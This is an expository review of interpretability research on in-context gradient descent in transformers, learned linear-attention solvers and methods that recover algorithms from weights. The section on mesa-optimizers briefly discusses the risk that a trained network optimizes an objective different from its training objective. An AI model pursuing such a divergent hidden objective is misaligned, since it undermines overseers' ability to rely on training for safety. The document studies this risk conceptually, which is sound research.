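The exact matches between weights and gradient descent all come from linear attention, but most language models use softmax attention. In their first study, von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step, and that two heads came much closer. For small scores, eᵃ is approximately 1 + a, so a softmax head weights each position by roughly a constant plus the score required for the gradient step. A second head can subtract the constant. In the trained weights, the unwanted off-diagonal entries of the two heads had nearly equal sizes and opposite signs, so they cancelled.

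*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies how this arrangement develops during training. It finds that softmax layers with at least two heads approximate a gradient-descent predictor with a correction for bias. The heads learn a preconditioned version of this predictor when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The softmax layers also outperform linear attention on sequences longer than those used in training.

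For classification, softmax has a more natural role. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, gave a one-layer network 100 labelled points on a sphere, divided into five classes. The boundaries between classes were different in every prompt. They show that a single softmax head can take one step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product xᵢ · x_q with another measure of similarity. In this case the measure is

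exp(−‖xᵢ − x_q‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For vectors of length 1, this is proportional to exp(xᵢ · x_q / σ²), which is what softmax computes before it normalises. The normalisation then acts as a learning rate that falls when many examples lie close to the query.

The trained network's predictions were almost the same as those of this algorithm with the best σ and learning rate. The researchers also extracted effective values for both from the trained weights and found that training had adapted σ to the task. When they fixed σ at a poor value, the network did much worse. A version with a good σ but a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full network but less confident.

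Training didn't always lead to the same strategy. Most networks attended to the examples most similar to the query and favoured their labels. Some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels, somewhat like the elimination heads in the network trained on algebra.

With a single layer, it is also debatable how much the words "gradient descent" add. The formula for one step from zero is the same as for a much older method, kernel smoothing, in which every example votes for its own target in proportion to its similarity to the query. Even the loss is ambiguous. Dragutinović and colleagues show that for classification, a first step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, leads to the same sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q) as a step on squared error. (There is one extra term, but it raises the score of every class equally and has no effect on the probabilities.)

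A second layer removes these ambiguities. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence with kernel smoothing but note that it holds for only one layer, since further layers can keep reducing the error. The two losses also differ at the second step, because squared error leaves yᵢ − Wxᵢ to be corrected and cross-entropy leaves yᵢ − softmax(Wxᵢ). Researchers could therefore tell which loss a deeper network is reducing by checking which of these errors it passes from one layer to the next.

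## Whether language models optimize in context

Language models may not use the same mechanism as the networks in the last section. Those networks trained on regression problems or on sequences with a simple hidden rule. Language models train on text, and their prompts contain things such as film reviews and capital cities rather than vectors with numerical targets.

People who say that a language model does gradient descent in context can also mean different things. They may mean that it fits a small internal model, such as a line, to the examples in the prompt, or that reading the examples changes the language model itself in much the way that training on them would. The best-known evidence from real language models concerns the second, bolder claim.

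### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from an identity. When gradient descent trains a linear layer with weights W₀, it adds a term eᵢxᵢᵀ for each example, where xᵢ is the input and eᵢ is the error signal multiplied by the learning rate. For a new input x, the trained layer gives

(W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x).

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with keys xᵢ, values eᵢ and query x. Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. Without the softmax, an attention head's output is a sum over the query's tokens plus a sum over the examples' tokens. Attending to the examples therefore has the same effect as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to a weight matrix, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the examples' keys and values. They call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning on the examples.

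The algebra is correct, but it applies to every linear attention head, including one with random weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the values contained the targets or the remaining errors, so the sum was a gradient of the squared error. Dai and colleagues call the values gradients only by analogy, so their argument depends on experiments.

The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. Each model was either given up to 32 examples in its prompt or trained on the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example. The training changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

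| Comparison of prompting with fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% | None given |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
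| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

The overlap in corrected answers is weaker evidence than it looks, since prompting answered about 76% of all queries correctly. The other similarities are well above chance but still low. Prompting also worked much better than this fine-tuning on some tasks. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 71% without examples, 74% after fine-tuning and 93% with the examples in its prompt.

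Dai and colleagues also added a running average of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note was already known to help language models, so the improvement is weak evidence for the analogy.

### Untrained networks score about as well

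Random changes are a weak baseline. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) used a better one, an untrained network with the same architecture. Such a network can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must come from something else.

They first corrected a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output without examples is z, and adding either of two unrelated random changes, r and r′, doubles its length. After scaling and subtraction, the changes point in the directions r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is 0.25, higher than either average in the table. Real changes need not be this large,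 but without the scaling the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

On the five tasks for which Deutch and colleagues report the baseline, the corrected similarity averages 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. For changes in attention within the query, the average is 0.22 for the trained network and 0.15 for the untrained one, a difference due mainly to two tasks. The measurements therefore provide little evidence that pretraining taught the model to imitate fine-tuning.

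There is also a structural reason to doubt that language models optimize in context. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on an error that passes back through all the later layers. During a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning without this mismatch, in which each layer's output is converted directly into a prediction of the next token and the layer learns only from that prediction's error. Its similarity to in-context learning was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, rising from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention changes. Both scores are still low, and the new method makes larger updates, which could account for some of the increase.

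Deutch and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts the work on regression. In that work, the gradient is that of a small function with a simple formula, and a layer can compute it from its inputs. A transformer's gradient with respect to its own weights is far more complicated.

### Example order and output probabilities

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the regression studies support the claim that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent, but not the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights.

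They also argue that prompting is too sensitive to the order of the examples to be equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients, so order makes no difference. If prompting were equivalent to it, reordering the examples would never change the output. They put eight news classification examples in ten different orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. Prompting was more sensitive to order than full-batch gradient descent, and than SGD and Adam, two common variants that can depend on order.

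Sensitivity to the order of examples rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against the account of Dai and colleagues, who trained on one example at a time, as Deutch and colleagues note. Gradient steps could also still occur somewhere inside the model. Earlier layers alter each example's representation using the examples before it, so a later layer that fitted a function to those representations would give different results for different orders.

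Shen and colleagues also object that the published constructions need query and key matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's are much denser. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match makes the matrices dense without changing what the network computes. A more serious difficulty is that the constructed step size is η/N, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples N.

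Their main experiment compared prompting with fine-tuning on up to eight examples. They trained either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one layer, for 200 passes over the examples. The ten most probable tokens under prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data to match prompting. On the news task, it scored 42% with eight examples. With 512, it scored 69%, about the same as prompting with a few examples.

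The gap in accuracy is good evidence that prompting isn't ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The token lists are less informative. Their small overlap doesn't show that prompting uses an algorithm other than gradient descent, because most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training times also had little overlap. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of weights for an implicit small model.

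### Predicting a process with a hidden state

A fairer test of the weaker claim is to give an ordinary language model data to fit and look for a fitting algorithm in its activations. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with hidden Markov models in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. An example of a hidden Markov model is a machine that switches at random among four settings and prints letters, with different letter frequencies in each setting. To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer has to keep a running estimate, called a belief, of the current setting.

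Twelve language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights were given only the letters. As the sequence grew, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the machine's probabilities. No single known algorithm matched the models' predictions across all 75 machines tested.

The researchers then examined Qwen3-1.7B. They reduced each activation to its main directions of variation and trained a linear probe to read the ideal belief from those directions. To test whether the model used the belief, they ran the model on one sequence and patched in the final position's activation from another sequence that implied a different setting. They replaced the whole activation, only its main directions, or only the part the probe reads.

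When the machine switched rarely and its letters were poor clues to its setting, the probe already worked well in the first three layers. Patching later layers redirected the prediction, but patching those first three did not, even when the patch replaced the whole activation. The early patches probably failed because later layers still read the original letters from earlier positions and recomputed the estimate.

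Bigram statistics, which predict the next letter from the current one alone, were easy to decode from the activations whether or not the machine required a longer memory. Patching them changed the prediction almost as much as patching the ideal belief when the current letter nearly identified the setting, but had almost no effect when it didn't. The influence of this information on the output therefore depended on the data in the prompt.

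OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, is an extreme case. Its activations also contained the ideal belief, but no patch moved its output towards the corresponding prediction. Replacing the whole activation in the last layers amounts to replacing the model's output with the one it gives for the other sequence, so the failure suggests that OLMo's predictions didn't follow the belief even without patching.

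Among the candidates Dai, Gao and colleagues compared, a linear predictor fitted to the last four letters had the best overall causal effect. They conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their evidence is stronger for the finite window than for gradient descent, because ridge regression can fit the same kind of predictor without taking gradient steps. Moreover, they patched the predictor's output, which would steer the model however it had fitted the predictor. They could also decode the fitted coefficients, but don't report patching them. Patching the coefficients would be a more direct test, because changing them should change how the model responds to letters it hasn't read yet.

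### Adding real gradient steps

Another approach is to give a model actual gradient steps and test whether they help. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) had models read 32,000-token books in chunks of 128 tokens. After a model predicted each chunk from the previous 2,048 tokens, Saka updated it with one gradient step on its next-token loss. The step changed one feed-forward matrix in each layer in the last quarter of the model. Saka reset the weights before the next book.

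| Model | Attention | Reduction in loss | Books improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 7% | 98 of 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 8% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 5% | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 0.5% | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 0.8% | 10 of 10 |

Gradient steps evidently helped the softmax models get more from the text than they otherwise did, and a longer context didn't have the same effect. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with the short window, 3.091 with the whole book in context, and 2.922 with the short window and gradient steps.

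The gradient steps seem to have taught the models a book's vocabulary and style but little of its content. On a test of retrieving facts from 4,000 tokens of text, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with the full text and 32% with only the last 2,048 tokens. When the model took gradient steps on the full text before being tested with only the last 2,048 tokens, it scored 31%. Attention and these gradient steps therefore have different effects, which is further evidence against equating prompting with fine-tuning.

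The hybrid models replace three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a layer that updates a small matrix by a learning rule as it processes tokens. Saka concludes that this rule already does what the extra gradient steps would do. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are different releases and may differ in other ways. Saka also recomputed the context from the last 2,048 tokens for each chunk, so the hybrid layers apparently had no more of the book to adapt to than softmax attention did. Training two models that differ only in these layers would be a cleaner test.

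### Layers with a learning rule built in

A linear attention layer can summarise all the tokens it has processed in one matrix S. For each token, it computes a key k and a value v and adds vkᵀ to S. To read from S, it multiplies S by a query q. Because the layer only adds to S, it can't replace an old value with a new one. If the same key, of length 1, arrives first with the value 2 and then with the value 5, reading with that key gives 7 instead of 5.

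DeltaNet instead corrects what S currently returns for the key. As Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) explain in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, this amounts to a gradient step on the squared error for the newest token,

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖².

The gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, so a step of size β changes S to

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ,

which is exactly DeltaNet's update. With β = 1, the key in the example returns 2 after the first token and 5 after the second. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks S by a variable amount at each token, so that old information fades.

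A single step corrects the newest pair but can introduce errors in older ones. Suppose the key (1, 0) arrives with the value 1, followed by the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 2. After the first token, S is (1, 0). It returns 0.6 for the second key, an error of 1.4, so DeltaNet adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and S becomes (1.84, 1.12). S now returns the correct value of 2 for the second key, but it returns 1.84 instead of 1 for the first.

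von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, avoid this by minimising the error over all the tokens so far. Their layer keeps two running sums, G = Σ vkᵀ and H = Σ kkᵀ, and its output is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q,

where Λ is a small penalty on large values. (The full version also lets older tokens fade.) With almost no penalty, the example gives S = (1, 1.75), which fits both pairs.

| Layer | Returned for the first key (target 1) | Returned for the second key (target 2) |
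|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| DeltaNet, β = 1 | 1.84 | 2 |
| MesaNet, negligible penalty | 1 | 2 |

MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in steps, instead of computing the inverse directly. The researchers normally allowed 30 steps, but stopping each calculation once it was accurate enough cut the average to about nine with no loss of performance. With zero steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with fading. Tumma and colleagues prove that DeltaNet's update gives the exact least-squares solution if each step is preconditioned with a suitably scaled inverse of H. Their practical version keeps only the diagonal of H because that is faster to compute.

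A better fit helps a language model somewhat. Among models with a billion weights, MesaNet predicted text better than DeltaNet. On tests of recalling information from the context, MesaNet scored 42% and DeltaNet 40%, while a softmax transformer scored 52%.

Researchers don't have to infer the update rule or the loss of these layers from the weights, because the designers chose both. For any prompt, a researcher can compute S exactly and see what it returns for a given key. But training determines which properties of a token its keys and values encode, and these vectors are as hard to interpret as any other activations. Each head solves its own regression problem, and a deep model combines many heads with feed-forward layers. A researcher can therefore know that a head is minimising squared error between keys and values without knowing which task the model has inferred from the prompt.

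### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

AI safety researchers took an interest in in-context gradient descent partly because it might be an example of a trained model that itself optimizes, which they had only theorised about. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish between being optimized and optimizing. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier doesn't generally optimize anything itself. A learning algorithm does, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on an objective.

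Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm, and base optimizer for the learning algorithm that produced it. They worry that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used to train it, in which case safety properties of the base optimizer might not carry over.

Whether in-context regression counts as optimization depends on how strictly one defines the term. Suppose a prompt lists the input 1 three times, with targets 0, 0 and 9, and the model must then predict the output at 1. The mean, 3, minimises squared error, the median, 0, minimises total absolute error, and 4.5 minimises the largest error. The linear attention networks from the last section move towards 3 whichever error the user wants to minimise, because their weights fix the loss as squared error, and they would need different weights to produce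 0.

One reason to call these networks optimizers is that each layer reduces a definite error, and a deeper network reduces it further. Critics reply that the network only computes one fixed function, which happens to be the gradient of squared error, and never operates on the loss itself. It couldn't take the gradient of another function that a user supplied. If computing a fixed function like this counts as optimization, every program optimizes something. For example, a program that doubles x maximizes −(y − 2x)², and one can invent a similar function for any other program. Von Oswald and colleagues show that even plain linear attention takes gradient steps on the loss −v · Sk. This makes the claim by Dai, Sun and colleagues true for linear attention, but only by choosing a loss for which it is true of every linear attention head.

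One way to keep the word "optimizer" useful is to reserve it for systems that adapt when their objective changes. On this view, the regression networks implement gradient descent on squared error but are not general optimizers. A better candidate would be a model that reads its objective from the prompt and answers 3, 0 or 4.5 depending on which error the user asks it to minimise. The objective would then be part of the in-context program.

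A model could pass that test without optimizing, by storing three formulas and using the prompt to choose among them. An unfamiliar objective is a better test because the model is less likely to have a stored formula for it. For example, if the penalty for an underestimate is three times the penalty for an overestimate of the same size, the total penalty is lowest at 9. Success on many such objectives would make a list of stored formulas less plausible, but the researcher would still have to look inside the model for candidate answers and something that scores them. There may be no sharp line between a flexible set of routines and an optimizer.

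MesaNet's layers run a real solver, which makes them clearer examples of optimization than anything yet found in a softmax language model. But people wrote the solver and chose squared error as its objective, while training determines only the keys, values and other settings that define each regression problem. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction when they relate their layer to mesa-optimization. Fitting a small table of associations is also far from the kind of objective that worries safety researchers, who are more concerned with networks that search through plans of action.

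### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers partly understand one example of learned planning outside language models. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls onto target squares. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to its own internal state. This one learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

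They found that the network stores its plan in parts of its state they call path channels. Each channel is a map of the grid for one direction of movement. A high value at a square means the network plans to push a box from that square in that direction. A plan to push a box right twice and then up appears as a trail of high values across two maps.

The weights between the channels encode how each move changes a box's position. Each time the network applies these weights, they extend the trails forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a trail runs into an obstacle, negative values appear at the obstacle and spread back along the trail. This is a form of backtracking, because it erases the trail's last few steps and lets the network switch to another route.

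In this network, the weights contain a rule for building plans, and the activations contain the plan for the current puzzle. The rule adapts to new goals in a limited sense, since moving a target square changes where the backward trails begin. But the account is partial, and it doesn't show that the network could pursue a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes off the targets.

None of the language-model studies above found a mechanism of this kind. The Sokoban network can reuse its weights for as many steps as it runs, but a transformer would have to fit a similar search into its layers or spread it over the tokens it generates.

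## Recovering algorithms from the weights

In most of the work on gradient descent, researchers wrote down an algorithm first and then checked whether a trained network matched it. Nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does. Several newer methods therefore start from the weights and either split them into parts simple enough to understand or convert them into a program.

These methods could recover a fixed routine or an interpreter. A fixed routine does the same job in every prompt, such as closing brackets, while an interpreter needs rules with blanks that the prompt fills in, such as "find the token that matches this one, whatever it is, and copy what followed it".

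### Splitting a weight matrix into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which computes the number v_c · x from its input x and outputs u_c multiplied by that number. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns.

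There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into a sum of pieces. Take the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input. It is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that copies the part of the input along (1, 1) and a piece that copies the part along (1, −1). If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs only one piece of the first split but both pieces of the second. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the better split depends on the inputs.

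Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the pieces on text, with four aims:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights. (An extra term makes up any remaining difference.)
2. As few pieces as possible matter on any given input.
3. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

A separate network reads the model's activations and estimates which pieces matter at each position in the text.

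The third aim requires that the output stay the same whichever combination of unneeded pieces is removed. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 3 to a number and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result, so both pieces matter. A weaker test that only removed all the unneeded pieces together would accept a useless decomposition with one piece for every training example, each built to reproduce the right output on that example. The stricter test rejects this decomposition because the other examples' pieces would interfere when switched on. Earlier versions of the method removed random combinations. The new version also searches for the most damaging combination, which is why its name includes "adversarial".

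### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 pieces, about 2% of those in use, mattered at each token position. Allowing up to four times as many pieces barely changed the number in use, which suggests that this number depends more on the model than on the method's settings.

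The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The differences in loss are small, but they correspond to a considerable drop in ability. Pieces of the decomposition that supposedly don't matter can also destroy the output together. In a search for damaging combinations, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps, where 0 would mean identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in unused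 parts of the network, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Many individual pieces are still easy to interpret. Some respond to opening brackets, and others to the first character of an emoticon. Changing what one emoticon piece writes made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces, as intended, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects.

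Most query and key pieces in the attention layers span several heads. One head in the model's second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But the behaviour comes from one query piece and one key piece, which are both active on over 96% of tokens and also act in other heads of the layer. Removing their interaction eliminates attention to recent tokens in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from the previous token, which may let the layer carry more information than one head could. Induction heads depend on this behaviour, so ablating a single previous-token head may remove only part of the mechanism they rely on.

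### Two measures of how queries and keys interact

The pieces also give a way to take apart a head's QK circuit. If query piece q is u_q v_qᵀ and key piece k is u_k v_kᵀ, the attention score from position i to position j is

score(i, j) = Σ (v_q · xᵢ)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of pieces. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, and u_q and u_k are the parts of the pieces that belong to the head in question. In the second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use, so each head's score is a sum of 720 terms.

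The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. Bushnaq and colleagues base their static measure on a rescaled version of this factor. The measure shows, for example, that the previous-token pair interacts strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones.

Even this measure requires one fact from data, namely whether v_q · x and v_k · x are usually positive or negative on real text. Reversing the signs of both u_q and v_q leaves the query piece unchanged but reverses the sign of the middle factor, so that sign alone doesn't show whether a pair attracts or repels attention. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they "cheat slightly" by taking the signs of v_q · x and v_k · x from the tokens on which each piece matters.

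The data-dependent measure includes all three factors, so it gives a pair's actual contribution to the score on a particular prompt. Suppose a query piece responds to "is" with a value of 3, a key piece responds to "it" with a value of 2 and to "she" with 0, and the middle factor is 1.5. The pair adds 9 to the score from "is" to "it" and nothing to the score from "is" to "she", even though the middle factor is the same in both cases.

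The model has a similar pair. Its query piece responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually has an effect only after words like "it" or "there". The weights contain the rule that a linking verb should attend to an earlier "it" if the prompt contains one. The rule is crude, since the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Likewise, for "f doubles; f(5)=", a static measure might show that a head attends from a function call to a definition with the same name, but not that the definition is "doubles". Even a pair's exact contribution to a score isn't enough to determine where the head attends, because the softmax compares total scores across all positions.

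### Circuits made of pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to explain single predictions by finding the smallest set of pieces that supports each one. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces alone raise this to 0.895, and they have a simple interpretation, in which some carry forward the information that "princess" is female and others detect that "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. But the probability falls below 0.0005 when the most damaging combination of the remaining pieces is also switched on. A set of 150 pieces keeps it at 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they are only a small part of how the model normally produces it.

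Closing a bracket is closer to in-context computation, because the model has to use information from earlier in the prompt. After "< u , v" it gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the corresponding set has 158 pieces. Attention in the second layer brings information about the open bracket to the final position, where it helps trigger a more specific search in the third layer. Removing the third layer's attention output pieces cuts the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer matches it to the open one.

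The network seems to be choosing among stored routines more than following a general rule to close whatever was opened, because many of the pieces are specific to angle brackets or to closing punctuation. A general rule would also work for a pair of delimiters that the prompt had just defined, but the researchers didn't test this.

Bushnaq and colleagues list several limitations that matter especially for in-context programs. Their procedure for grouping pieces into larger components looks only for pieces that matter at the same position. They give induction heads as an example of a circuit it would miss, because the query and key pieces may never matter at the same position. They also didn't study how attention pieces combine across layers into larger structures. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but nobody can calculate the output from such a graph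 without running the original model. To explain an interpreter, researchers would have to predict what it does on new programs. In principle, explanations of individual prompts should combine into broader ones, because pieces needed for one prompt shouldn't disturb another. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure that their decomposition is robust enough for this to work.

### Induction heads in pieces

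An induction head is a good test for these methods because researchers already know its mechanism. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method, which had no adversary, to a toy transformer with two attention layers of one head each. Each sequence consists of random tokens and a marker that appears twice, at a random position and at the end. The network has to output the token that followed the first marker.

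The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. In the first layer, one piece of the key matrix makes each token's key match the query from the next position, so the token after the marker attends to the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. The query and key matrices of both layers and the first layer's value matrix each needed only one piece, but the second layer's value matrix needed eleven. Christensen and Smith attribute this to the matrix having to convey which of 128 tokens to copy.

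This toy network is limited because its second layer has only one query piece and one key piece. Every score is the product of one number from the query and one from the key, so all queries rank the earlier positions in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The head can look for "the token after the marker", but it can't look for the token after A when the current token is A and the token after B when it is B. The network can therefore vary the token it copies but not the token it matches. A full induction head can vary both, which is why the matching table that Muşat and colleagues found has a large entry for each of its 32 tokens.

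In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed the language model GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices. Their method ties each piece to a pattern in the activations because, they argue, the weights alone don't specify which of the many possible pieces the model uses. They then examined sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, and that the model has to complete with the other's name. In one induction head, they found a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to tokens after names. Deleting the pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern.

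But this falls short of the matching rule, because a piece for "token after a name" doesn't distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary". Cao and colleagues acknowledge they didn't isolate the more specific signal. An interpreter has to make this kind of distinction whenever a prompt defines both f and g.

Cao and colleagues also tested their method on larger models, but decomposed only one matrix from each. They gave a language model four examples that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out, so guessing would score 20%. Pieces from their method scored 62% on Gemma-2-2B and 57% on Qwen-3-8B, while pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 20% and 22%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older method, because Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all of a model's matrices together.

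### Training networks with few weights

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

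One task depends on a definition in the prompt. The code begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and later the model has to continue the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that the model uses two attention heads:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token for the set or the empty string.
2. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that token, and copies the type to the final position.

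The structure resembles an induction head, with a variable's name in place of the repeated token. It uses four channels for queries and keys and three for values, where a channel is a single number in a vector. These channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network.

This is the closest any of these weight-based methods has come to finding an interpreter for code, since the prompt supplies the type and the circuit looks it up. But in the version of the task that Gao and colleagues traced, the variable is always called "current". They don't show that the same channels would handle any name, or distinguish two variables when one is a set and the other a string. They also say the circuit may be hard to understand without examples of the task, so the weights alone may not be enough to explain it, even when nearly all of them are zero.

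Tests were more successful for an account of a simpler routine, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. On this account, the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. A very long list should then dilute the average and make a nested list look flat, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested. Both changes caused the predicted errors, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting errors on new kinds of input is much better evidence for an account than reproducing correct answers.

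#### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights in such models have a simple description. They set one feed-forward weight to zero and recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those positions. A description passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only where it applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

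They estimate that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description. The figures are lower under their strictest test, which requires a description to hold reliably on ten fresh samples of text. About 15% of the non-zero weights passed in the model from Gao and colleagues and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

These descriptions cover only when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge is less than a full understanding of it. The method is also poorly suited to finding an interpreter. It leaves out attention weights, which route information from a definition to where it is used. And the language model that writes the descriptions is given only eight tokens on either side of each affected position, so it would probably miss a weight whose role depends on a definition fifty tokens earlier.

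### Extracting a whole program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* aims to recover a complete program that someone could run, rather than a collection of readable parts. The method first translates the weights into a program, then shortens it by removing lines that have little effect on the output and replacing learned matrices with simple named operations where it can. This reduced the program for one four-layer network, which finds the most frequent token in a string, from more than 16 million lines to three.

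The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a decompilation as successful if the resulting program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Network works on longer inputs | Successful decompilations |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 9 of 14 |
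| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

This fits the idea that networks generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a simple program. But the test is stricter for the other networks, because the program also has to reproduce their mistakes on long inputs. When the researchers considered only the lengths used in training, they could decompile some of those networks but not others.

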